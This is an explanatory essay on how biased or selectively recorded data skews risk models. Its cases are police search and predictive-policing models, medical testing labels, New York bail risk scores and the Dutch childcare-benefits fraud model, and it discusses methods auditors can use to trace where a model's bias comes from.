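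The bias reversal theorem compares models trained on the records of more and less biased officers, not the treatment of Black and white people, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will treat Black people well. A model trained on finds could still recommend searching Black people more often than white people. The theorem implies only that the model would recommend at least as many searches of Black people if it had been trained on the records of less biased officers.

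The reversal also occurs when prejudice produces fewer labels for a group rather than more. Suppose that among both white and Black applicants for a job, half have an 80% chance of doing well and half have a 60% chance. A prejudiced manager hires every white applicant but only the stronger half of Black applicants. A model trained on how the hired workers performed would predict 70% for white applicants and 80% for Black applicants. Because the true average for Black applicants is also 70%, the model is less accurate about them but favours them. Rambachan and Roth point out that, by the same logic, a model might disfavour a group if the decision makers who produced its data had explicitly favoured that group.

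### When the reversal fails

The reversal depends on officers acting on something missing from the data. If the records in the example showed which half each person belonged to, the first model would predict 40% for the riskier half of both races. The officers' extra searches would add data about lower-risk Black people without changing the model's prediction for anyone else.

The reversal also depends on accurate records of finds. Rambachan and Roth exclude what they call label bias, which here would mean officers fabricating evidence against Black people or ignoring evidence against white people. If officers in the example planted drugs on one in five of the Black people who were carrying nothing, the recorded rate of finds would rise from 25% to 40%, the same as for white people, and the reversal would disappear. If they planted drugs on more people than that, the first model would rate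 Black people as the riskier group.

Other assumptions are less demanding. Officers can make random errors in judging risk, provided the errors follow a suitable distribution and are independent of a person's unrecorded behaviour and of whether the person is carrying contraband. The theorem covers officers who apply a lower threshold for searching one group, but Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that the results could differ if officers relied on stereotypes or judged one group's risk less accurately.

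Removing race from the inputs makes the direction of the bias harder to predict. Nothing changes if the other inputs reveal race perfectly, but otherwise the benefit can go to people the officers weren't biased against. Suppose biased officers search extra Black pedestrians, mostly in one park. Few of those pedestrians are carrying anything, so the model lowers its prediction for everyone in that park. If most people there are white, white people get most of the benefit.

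Rambachan and Roth illustrated their results with records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme. The records covered over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They kept only the searches, whose results were known, and only those of Black and non-Hispanic white people. They used some of these records to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband. In the rest, they pretended that officers had not searched the people with the lowest estimates, using a lower cut-off for Black people to simulate bias. To represent the unrecorded information, they let the simulated officers use the real officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", but withheld it from the final models.

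As the simulated bias increased, the number of Black people in the top half of predicted risk fell when the model learned from finds among people searched, but rose with the other two labels. This is evidence that the effect can persist in messy data, but it doesn't show what a model trained on New York's original records would do. The researchers added the extra bias themselves, in the form their theory assumes, and they started with people real officers had already chosen to search.

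They also had to assume that the recorded finds were true. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, give some reason to doubt this about New York, citing a former narcotics detective who testified that members of his squad had invented drug charges against innocent people to meet arrest quotas. His testimony doesn't show how many finds in the stop-and-frisk data are false, but an auditor could not assume that none are.

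### Patients whom nobody tested

Medical datasets commonly count untested patients as healthy, which is the same mistake as counting unsearched people as clean. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, call this "disparate censorship" when doctors test some groups less than others. Some definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, require a blood culture, so a patient who never had one counts as not having sepsis.

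The recorded label is the true condition multiplied by whether a doctor tested for it, the same product, Y × S, that the third police model predicts. But here the neglected group looks healthier than it is. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women have a heart condition, and doctors test 80% of the men who have it but only 40% of the women. If the tests are perfect, the records show the condition in 8% of men and 4% of women. A hospital that used a model trained on these records to decide whom to test would test women even less. Unlike the developers of the care-management software, this hospital chose the right thing to predict, but it recorded the condition for only some of the people who had it.

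Training only on tested patients avoids the false negatives, but it may discard much of the data and leave the model unreliable for people unlike those tested. As a compromise, Chang and Wiens first train one model to predict illness among tested patients and another to predict who gets tested. They then replace each untested patient's "healthy" label with an estimated probability of illness, retrain the illness model, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. During retraining, they use each patient's predicted chance of being tested to adjust for unequal testing.

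The researchers tried this on the records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood culture. Because nearly all the patients had results, they could hide some of the results, simulate different testing biases, and compare the predictions with the original labels. Their method reduced the difference in the model's performance between Black and white patients without making it generally worse at ranking patients by risk.

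An auditor should be careful about applying this method to police searches. It assumes that the recorded facts are enough to predict the illness, but bias reversal happens because officers know something relevant that isn't recorded. Researchers can sometimes handle that problem by comparing strict and lenient decision makers, as they have done with bail judges.

### Predicting crime from police records

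Predictive policing systems use past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. PredPol, for many years one of the best-known American systems, forecast places. It borrowed a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same area:

predicted rate = background rate + the sum of θωe^(−ωt) over past crimes

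Here t is the time since each crime, θ sets how strongly one crime raises the prediction, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades.

The formula uses only recorded crimes. If officers don't patrol a street, they won't discover drug dealing there, and the formula counts those missing crimes as zero. This is similar to treating unsearched people as clean, so the system would probably inherit the bias in where officers patrol.

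In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested how police records affect predictive policing in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police data for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

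PredPol's defenders had some fair objections to the Oakland study. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated the company, pointed out that the study contained no predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Richardson and colleagues note that the company also excluded drug offences from its product because officers have so much discretion over them. Defenders also objected that PredPol used crime reports rather than arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data was a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified the description.

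Excluding drug offences should reduce the problem but not remove it. Burglary victims usually call the police wherever they live, but people who distrust the police may not report crimes, and officers decide how to record the ones they hear about. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined real PredPol predictions and found that the software was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer white residents and more Black and Latino ones. This comparison can't show how much of the difference reflected real crime, because there was no independent count of burglaries comparable to the drug survey.

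A study in Los Angeles by PredPol's founders found that police arrested people of colour at about the same rate whether the software or human analysts had chosen the areas to patrol. This helps compare the software with the analysts it replaced, but it is weak evidence that either was fair, because human analysts often use the same records.

### How a small difference becomes a large one

The forecasts also affect the next day's records. If officers go where the software sends them and find crimes there, those crimes raise the next forecast for the same place. To simulate this, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city kept growing.

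In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explained why with a simple model. A police force has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains a ball for each crime recorded so far, labelled with the neighbourhood where the crime was recorded. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the neighbourhood on the label, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball with that label is added to the urn.

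Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the officer's time followed the true crime rates, B would get about 52% of the visits. But the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is:

0.11b / (0.10a + 0.11b)

where a and b are the current shares of balls for A and B. If the urn starts evenly split, this is about 52%. Once B has 60% of the balls, B can expect about 62% of the new ones, and at 90% it can expect nearly 91%. B's expected share of new balls is always larger than its current share, so in the long run almost all visits go to B. If the two neighbourhoods have identical crime rates, the urn settles at a random split that depends on the balls it started with, and the officer's visits never correct it.

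Nobody in this model is prejudiced. The officer discovers crime at its true rate in both places, and the software applies the same rule to each. The starting balls could reflect past bias, but when crime rates differ, the runaway effect can occur without it.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can report a burglary in A while the officer is in B. Suppose the true crime rates are 10% in A and 30% in B, so B should get 75% of the visits. If discovered and reported crimes carry equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B about 82%, a much smaller error than with discovered crimes alone.

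Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some records of discovered crimes before the software uses them. If an officer spends 90% of days in neighborhood A and 10% in B, and crime is equally common in both, the officer will discover about nine crimes in A for every one in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves an average of 0.9 records for each, which matches the equal crime rates. They simulated this using PredPol's algorithm and the Oakland data. Without the correction, the predictions varied wildly between runs and didn't settle at the right ratio. With it, they were still noisy but stayed around that ratio.

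A police force could apply this remedy without access to the vendor's code, but it would need to know where officers went and whether a resident or an officer first noticed each crime. The method also depends on discovered and reported crimes both tracking the true crime rate. If officers overlook crime in one neighbourhood, or residents there have stopped calling the police, the correction may not work.

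### Records of unlawful policing

Richardson and colleagues looked for places where even the individual records were suspect. They identified thirteen American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under official investigation or court-supervised agreements for corrupt, biased or otherwise illegal police practices. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the predictive system. In the other four, the public evidence was inconclusive.

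The researchers often could not find out whether the software used the available data, because the systems were kept secret. Their strongest case was Chicago, whose Strategic Subject List scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The score used arrests for drugs, weapons and violence, whether or not a court had convicted the person. Federal investigators found that the city's police had a pattern of unconstitutional conduct that disproportionately affected Black and Latino residents. They also found inaccurate police reports, some of which had led to false arrests and convictions. The data the city released in 2017 covered 398,684 people, and 56% of Chicago's Black men under 30 had a score.

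The list could also generate more police records about the people on it. Richardson and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation study, which found that people on an early version of the list were 50% more likely than similar people to have at least one contact card, the form officers fill in after a street stop. The study found no reduction in gun violence.

Police sometimes falsify records for reasons that have little to do with race. More than a hundred retired senior New York officers said in a survey that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Other accounts described commanders visiting crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. Software trained on those records would underestimate serious crime in the affected precincts and might send too few officers there. The commanders who skewed the records did so deliberately, but to improve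 the figures rather than to influence where a future algorithm would send patrols.

### Predictive policing in 2026

Several American cities have abandoned these systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*, Los Angeles in 2019 ended Operation LASER, which gave people a "chronic offender score", after the police department's inspector general questioned whether anyone could isolate the programme's effect. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, records bans on predictive policing in Santa Cruz in 2020 and Oakland in 2021.

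PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and then shut down, as The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported. Its customers moved to SoundThinking, another policing technology company, which said it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction code. SoundThinking had its own software, which Jaspreet Momi describes as forecasting risk from recorded crime patterns and local features such as vacant lots and laundromats.

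The approach still has supporters. Jillian Snider argues in the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) that transparent place-based prediction is a natural extension of sending patrols to crime hot spots, a practice with strong evidence behind it. She finds that other uses have more mixed results. Amnesty International UK reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of police forces in Britain were using predictive systems.

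Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a predictive US Border Patrol system that scans records from automated licence plate readers and flags vehicles with "suspicious" travel patterns for officers to pull over. Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page quotes a September 2026 report by 404 Media that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police. If an agency retrains a system like this on what officers find in the vehicles, the labels will again be selective. They could reverse or reinforce an existing bias, depending partly on whether the developers leave out unsearched drivers or count them as innocent.

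### Why motives don't predict the direction of bias

In the invented example, the officers may have searched every Black person out of open prejudice, and the developer may have accidentally counted unsearched people as clean by using software that filled blank cells with zeros. The resulting model would rate Black people as riskier. If the developer had dropped the blank rows instead, the model would rate Black people as safer, even though everyone's motives would be the same.

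An auditor who called this bias "systematic" might investigate the officers, find plenty of prejudice, and wrongly conclude that any model trained on their searches must be biased against Black people. An auditor who called it "systemic" would look at the police department's routines, which are worth examining but don't determine the direction of the model's bias either. In both cases, the auditor also needs to read the code that prepares the training data.

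Testing the model alone could mislead an auditor too. In a paired test, the first model would predict 40% for a white person and 25% for an otherwise identical Black person. The auditor might report a bias against white people, which would be correct about the model but would misdescribe a police force that searches every Black pedestrian. The lower rate of finds among Black people is a sign that officers may be searching them on weaker grounds, although such comparisons can mislead when risk is distributed differently within the two groups.

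The auditor therefore has to find out how each record came to exist. For a search, this means asking who decided to search, what they could see that the file omits, and whether they had any reason to falsify the result. For a crime report, it means asking whether a resident called or a patrol happened to be there. The auditor also needs to check whether the data has a blank or a zero where nobody looked, since the two can push the model in opposite directions.

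## Bail risk scores in New York: tracing bias to each input

When a New York judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses differences between strict and lenient judges to account for these missing outcomes. It then calculates how much each input to a bail risk score raises or lowers the scores of Black defendants. The New York figures come from the September 2024 draft. An economics journal published the final version, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, in June 2025.

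### Comparing people with the same misconduct potential

A bail hearing in New York City usually lasts a few minutes. The judge sees the charge, the criminal record and a recommendation from a simple risk tool, and can release the defendant, set bail or refuse it. Judges have to release most people while limiting pretrial misconduct, which Arnold and colleagues define as a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

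The data cover 567,687 cases from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants. Among those released, 27% of white defendants and 34% of Black defendants missed court or had a new arrest.

A risk score that rates Black defendants higher on average might therefore be picking up a real difference in outcomes. To allow for this, Arnold and colleagues compare Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning whether the person would miss court or have a new arrest if a judge released them. The racial gap is ∆ in this regression:

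score = α + ∆ × Black + φ × misconduct potential + error

The variable "Black" is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones, and misconduct potential is 1 or 0. If ∆ is 0.025, Black defendants score on average 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. A score that leaves out race applies the same formula to everyone, so this entire gap is systemic discrimination in the economists' sense.

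### Splitting the gap between the inputs

The risk tools that New York's judges have used are linear, so each score is a weighted sum of the inputs. For any score of this kind, the gap splits exactly into one piece per input:

∆ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + Γ₃β₃ + …

Here β is the weight on an input. Γ is the racial gap in that input among people with the same misconduct potential.

Suppose a score has only two inputs, the number of past convictions and the number of past missed court dates, and each conviction or missed date adds 5 percentage points. Among people with the same misconduct potential, Black defendants have on average 0.4 more convictions and 0.1 more missed dates than white defendants. The pieces are:

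Convictions: 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 points

Missed court dates: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 points

Convictions account for four-fifths of the total gap of 2.5 points. The convictions could differ because police and prosecutors pursued Black residents more readily for the same conduct.

An input with a large racial gap has no effect on a risk score if its weight is zero. An input that lowers scores can raise Black defendants' scores relative to white defendants' if it is more common among white defendants. In the New York data, 6.9% of white defendants and 2.7% of Black defendants faced a drunk-driving charge. If a score treated that charge as a sign of low risk, it would lower the scores of a larger share of white defendants than Black defendants.

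### What lenient judges reveal

The calculation requires the misconduct potential of all defendants, including the 28% whom judges detained. If the court assigned cases to judges at random and one judge released everyone, that judge's cases could be used to estimate it. No judge released everyone, but the New York data include 265 judges with very different release rates.

Arnold and colleagues first estimate each judge's release rate, and then the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released. They plot one against the other and extend the pattern to a release rate of 100%. Suppose the judges look like this:

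| Release rate | Misconduct among people released |
|---|---|
| 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 36% |

When a judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, about 31 of those released commit misconduct. If 36 of the 100 would have committed misconduct if released, then about 5 of the 10 people this judge detained would have too.

The researchers repeat the exercise for combinations, such as misconduct by Black defendants and misconduct by people with a felony conviction. Those averages are enough to calculate Γ for every input, so the researchers don't have to guess what any particular detained person would have done.

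The method depends on several assumptions. One is that judges receive similar defendants, so the researchers compare judges within the same courtroom, shift, weekday, month and year. A rotating calendar assigns judges to shifts, which makes it hard for a lawyer or police officer to choose a judge. Arnold and colleagues found little evidence that lenient judges received defendants with different records or charges.

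The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. This could fail if setting bail gives people more reason to return to court, because they would otherwise lose their money. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, who introduced the method in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), call this assumption untestable but reasonable, and cite research that found no separate effect of the bail amount.

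The remaining assumption is about the shape of the curve beyond the most lenient judges. Some judges release 85% or more of their defendants, so the curve must be extrapolated over roughly the last 15 percentage points, or somewhat less after adjustment for court and time. In the 2022 study, a straight line implies that 40.0% of all Black defendants and 33.8% of all white defendants would commit misconduct if released, while a more flexible curve gives 43.6% and 34.6%. Without a curve, the figure for Black defendants could be anywhere from 23.1%, if no detained person would have committed misconduct, to 53.6%, if all of them would have.

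To check the method, the researchers used it to estimate average predicted misconduct, which they could calculate for every defendant from recorded characteristics. The extrapolated averages came close to the true ones, although the confidence interval for white defendants narrowly missed the true average. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out errors caused by things judges noticed that nobody recorded.

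### Which way the inputs pushed

Arnold and colleagues built a conventional risk score by training a linear model on released defendants only. It used 12 inputs covering sex, age, the current charge, past convictions, past missed court dates and past arrests while awaiting trial. It did not use race.

Nearly all the inputs raised Black defendants' scores relative to those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. For example, a third of Black defendants had a past felony conviction, compared with just under a quarter of white defendants, and a clear gap remained among people with the same potential. The model gave these convictions a positive weight, so the gap raised Black defendants' relative scores.

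The model's average score was 34.1% for Black defendants and 31.1% for white defendants. Among people with the same potential for misconduct, a gap of 2.5 points, or 8%, remained. The higher measured misconduct of Black defendants therefore explains very little of the difference in scores. The estimate changes only slightly with the method of extrapolation, from 2.4 points with a straight line to 2.7 with a quadratic curve.

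Even a gap of 2.5 points can matter, because decisions depend on cut-offs. If judges had followed the score while detaining the same share of people as before, their release rate for Black defendants would have been around 5% lower than for white defendants with the same potential.

The gap depends a good deal on what counts as misconduct. It was 2.4 points when only new arrests counted and 1.1 points when only missed court dates did, although missed court dates are also less common than misconduct of either kind. The 2022 study notes that New York law instructed judges to consider only whether a defendant would appear in court, so an auditor of a real score in the city should probably start with the smaller figure.

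### Why the corrected model was more accurate

To correct the inputs, Arnold and colleagues subtract each racial gap from Black defendants' values and retrain the model. In the two-input example, they would subtract 0.4 from every Black defendant's count of convictions and 0.1 from the count of missed dates. Every Γ is then zero, so ∆ is zero too. This result follows from arithmetic and is not a finding about New York. It holds only to the extent that the estimated gaps are accurate.

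The corrected model was also more accurate, with a mean squared error 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for misconduct, 0 for none). Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", because making a model fairer usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

But the corrected model differs from the conventional one in two ways. It removes the racial gaps, and it also uses the lenient-judge estimates to fit the weights to all defendants rather than only those whom judges released. The researchers tried the second change alone:

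| Model | Racial gap at equal potential | Error (conventional = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 points | 100 |
| Fitted to all defendants | 2.7 points | about 87.5 |
| Fitted to all defendants, with corrected inputs | 0 | 87.9 |

All the improvement in accuracy came from accounting for the defendants who were jailed. Judges try to detain the riskiest defendants, partly using things they notice at the hearing, so a model trained only on released defendants learns from unusually safe people. Correcting the inputs for race then reduced accuracy slightly. That loss seems well worth accepting to narrow the racial gap, but a court could have made the first change without the second, improving accuracy and leaving the gap in place.

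The conventional model was also easy to beat. Its squared error was 0.24. If about 39% of defendants would commit misconduct, as the flexible curve in the 2022 study suggests, giving everyone a score of 39% would produce about the same error (0.39 × 0.61 ≈ 0.24). The model may still have ranked people usefully, since squared error also penalises scores that are too low for everyone. The accuracy figures depend on the same extrapolation as the racial gaps, because nobody observed the detained defendants' outcomes.

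Courts that don't assign judges almost at random might still be able to use the correction. When the researchers estimated the racial gaps from released defendants alone, the corrected model's remaining gap was 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But they needed the near-random assignments to measure that remaining gap, and another court's data might give a different result.

### Limits of the measure

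The input-by-input split works only for linear models. In a more complicated model, a conviction might matter a lot for a 20-year-old and hardly at all for a 50-year-old, so it has no single weight to multiply. These models can also be biased. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) studied machine-learning recommendations that would have released white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with identical potential for pretrial misconduct. A court could remove the average gap in a complicated score by subtracting it from every Black defendant's score, but it would not learn which inputs had produced the gap.

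Closing this gap also leaves the score unfair by other definitions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that some appealing definitions of fairness conflict except in special cases. Suppose 30 of 100 white defendants and 40 of 100 Black defendants would commit misconduct. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who would and 20% of those who wouldn't. It flags 32 white defendants, of whom 18 (56%) would commit misconduct, and 36 Black defendants, of whom 24 (67%) would. The tool flags people with the same potential for misconduct at the same rate regardless of race, but the flagged Black defendants are more likely to commit misconduct than the flagged white defendants. Making that likelihood equal would require flagging people with the same potential at different rates depending on their race.

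"True" misconduct potential also reflects policing, because new arrests count as misconduct and depend partly on where officers patrol. Arnold and colleagues say in the 2022 study that differences in potential may come from policing, housing or jobs, but their method takes those differences as given. It can therefore show no gap in a score even when the score's label is biased. Auditors of the care-management software likewise found no gap when they compared its predictions with cost.

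### The legal risk of correcting with race

The corrected model requires a defendant's race to produce a score. If a Black defendant and a white defendant have identical files, the subtraction gives them different inputs. With the weights in the two-input example unchanged, the Black defendant would score 2.5 points lower. The corrected score therefore fails a paired test, which the conventional score passes because it does not use race.

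Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that a court could face a discrimination claim under US law whichever score it uses. The conventional score may lead to a disparate impact claim because people with the same potential get different average scores, while the corrected score may lead to a disparate treatment claim because it uses race explicitly.

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, defend a more limited use of race, in which it helps train the model but is ignored when scoring a person. In their invented data, a model trained without race adds 70.7 points for a criminal record, while one trained with race adds 54.1. The 16.6-point difference arose because the record was acting as a proxy for race. Their method keeps the smaller weight and enters the same average value for race in everybody's file, so people whose files differ only in race get the same score.

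This is easier to defend as equal treatment, but it leaves criminal records unchanged. If biased policing gave a Black defendant an extra conviction, that conviction still adds 54.1 points. Yang and Dobbie know of no government that adjusts what a past conviction means according to the offender's race, which is roughly what the New York correction does. They describe the use of race at the scoring step as "a potentially different story".

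Arnold and colleagues mention an alternative that chooses the weights so that the inputs' contributions to bias cancel out. If race is not an input, this also gives identical files identical scores. But it could produce strange rules. In the two-input example, a weight of 0.01 on convictions would require a weight of −0.04 on missed court dates, so missing a court date would lower a defendant's score. With a dozen inputs the result might be less absurd, but a judge might still struggle to explain it.

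Legal scholars disagree about how much race-conscious correction the law allows. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that courts should first ask whether a correction counts as discrimination, because not every race-conscious attempt to reduce bias triggers legal scrutiny. Persad, writing about medicine in *Antiracist Medicine in Colorblind Courts*, expects policies that classify people by race to have difficulty surviving strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. A review from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, describes how the effects of the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions have spread to disputes over scholarships, contracts and housing.

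In a rule that took effect on 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes. Title VI can apply to state and local courts. A court system that keeps a conventional score now has less to fear from the department, but one that corrects the score by race still risks a constitutional challenge.

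### What an auditor can do with the ranking

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes the regulation of discrimination as fundamentally a problem of attribution, and warns that tracing a disparity to its source can be enormously difficult. An auditor can use the New York method to do part of this tracing for a linear score. The auditor ranks the inputs by how much each adds to the gap, without asking whether anyone meant to disadvantage Black defendants. If convictions contribute 2 points and missed court dates half a point, the auditor should look at convictions first.

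Comparing defendants with the same misconduct potential is better than the common practice of comparing defendants with the same criminal record. In the 2022 study, judges released white defendants 4.2 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. The estimate fell to 3.5 points when the researchers also held criminal history and charge constant, because some of the disparity worked through those characteristics.

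To find out what would happen if a court deleted an input, the auditor would have to retrain the model without it and measure the gap again. The ranking doesn't predict this because past felony and misdemeanour convictions overlap, so a model that lost one would probably put more weight on the other.

A large contribution also doesn't prove that a record is biased. The New York inputs include age and sex, which also differ between Black and white defendants with the same potential, but police decisions don't determine a defendant's age. An auditor needs a separate reason to think that an institution's decisions distorted an input. Convictions are a plausible candidate because they depend on whom officers stop, what prosecutors charge and who pleads guilty.

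Even then, an auditor cannot tell from the calculation whether the distortion was deliberate. Suppose a police commander in one city ordered officers to search Black teenagers for drugs, and this gave Black defendants 0.4 extra convictions. Suppose the same 0.4 arose in another city because commanders sent patrols wherever residents complained most. Both cities would get the same Γ and the same 2 points. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would need patrol orders, charging policies and testimony from the years when the defendants were convicted, and the agency that owns the risk score may hold none of these.

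The score's designer could also have biased it deliberately. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a hypothetical decision maker who detains anyone with an estimated risk of at least 30%. In the example, 20% of defendants of each race would reoffend. The decision maker uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and rates them all at 20%. Although the threshold is the same for everyone, only the Black defendants rated at 40% are detained. An auditor couldn't tell from the scores and outcomes alone whether the designer had ignored information about white defendants or never had it. The auditor would have to find out what data the designer had and who decided not to use it.

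## Dutch benefit fraud scoring: a deliberate variable inside an institutional routine

The New York calculation doesn't show an auditor why somebody chose an input. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials deliberately made citizenship an input to a risk model, and the government eventually had to explain their reasons to parliament. But that choice was only one of several decisions that harmed thousands of families, and some of the others look much more like routine administration.

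### What happened to the families

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. In 2020 about 583,000 households received this benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance, works out later what each family was entitled to, and reclaims any excess. Between 2005 and 2019 it wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and told them to repay their benefits in full.

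Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on a parliamentary inquiry from the previous year, reports that a family could lose its entire benefit over a mistake as small as a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share of the fees. Debts easily reached tens of thousands of euros. Some parents lost their jobs or homes, some marriages broke up, and the authorities placed some of the children in care.

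The recovery rule applied to everyone but cost poor families the most. A low-income household could receive up to 96% of its childcare costs, and a high-income household 33.3%. Suppose two families each spend €15,000 a year on childcare and forget a signature. The poorer family has to repay €14,400 and the richer one about €5,000.

The tax authority also inferred culpability from the size of a debt. If it had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, it assumed without checking that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. These parents could not repay in instalments. Officials used the threshold only to process thousands of payment plan requests faster.

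### A citizenship question in the risk model

From April 2013 the authority's benefits office used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model and published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. In November 2021 Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for benefits, gave parliament a fuller account in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*.

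Employees and data specialists chose several dozen possible inputs, such as family income and the distance between home and nursery. The label was whether a check had found an application correct or incorrect. The training program tested which inputs helped predict the label and gave each of those a weight. Every month, the model gave each application awaiting a decision a score from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

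One input recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers were worth 8 and −1 points. The office's director confirmed that not being a citizen raised the risk score, although she said that only a combination of indicators could produce a high one. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated people with dual nationality as Dutch.

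The labels also had problems. Most of the first examples were applications that staff had checked by hand. Later the office also trained the model on applications that the model itself had selected, which can create a feedback loop like the ones in predictive policing. The office added some randomly chosen applications too, which should have weakened any such loop, though it isn't clear by how much.

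Selection could delay a new applicant's first payment by several months. Amnesty International says the office suspended benefits as soon as the model selected someone, but according to the Ministerie van Financiën, people already receiving the benefit kept their existing payments and waited only for any increase they had requested. But the ministry also says the office sometimes failed to record documents parents sent in, and then wrongly reduced their benefit.

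It isn't clear how many of the families the model brought to the tax authority's attention. A separate team investigated suspected fraud organised by childcare providers, and parents could come under suspicion because of the nursery they used. Amnesty International calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the affair.

### How the nationality data came to light

According to the tax publisher Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationalities in an Excel file. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents lost their benefit, nearly all of them of foreign descent. This rough comparison of outcomes was good evidence that something was wrong, but it could not show whether the cause was the risk model, an official's suspicion of the nursery, or something else.

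The data protection authority received a tip-off in April 2017 and questioned the tax authority. The tax authority replied in July that it had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the benefits director admitted that this reply had been partly wrong and partly incomplete. Investigators visited the office that month, interviewed staff and demanded documents, including scorecards. Citizenship appeared on the scorecards from March 2016 until it was dropped in October 2018. The office had not documented earlier model training, so the tax authority's own statement was the only evidence that it had used citizenship since 2013.

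The tip-off was right that the benefits system held second nationalities, which were still on file for 1.4 million people in May 2018. But it would have been a poor guide to testing the risk model, which never used them. A paired test would have found no difference between dual nationals and other Dutch citizens, but would have immediately found one between citizens and non-citizens.

Staff had searched the database by nationality to look for organised fraud, but an employee said he had deleted all the queries because of privacy rules. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore could not establish how often staff ran these searches or what they did with the results.

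The parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the Dutch cabinet resigned the following month. A second, broader inquiry into fraud policy reported in February 2024 that government, parliament and the courts had all failed people.

### Five layers of responsibility

Investigators found so much that we can separate the decisions that produced the harm, which is rarely possible with a deployed system.

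| Layer | Was it planned? | Did anyone intend harm to a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Political demand to fight fraud | Yes | The stated target was fraudsters |
| Harsh recovery rules | Yes | No evidence of it, though poor families lost most |
| Citizenship as an input | Yes | Officials meant to treat non-citizens as riskier; no evidence that they wanted them to face false accusations |
| Weights in the model | No, training set them | No |
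| Staff reviewing cases without reasons | Yes | No evidence of it |

Political demand for action against benefit fraud grew from 2011 and became stronger after the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough to cover its own costs. This requirement rewarded officials for reclaiming money whether or not the parent had done anything wrong.

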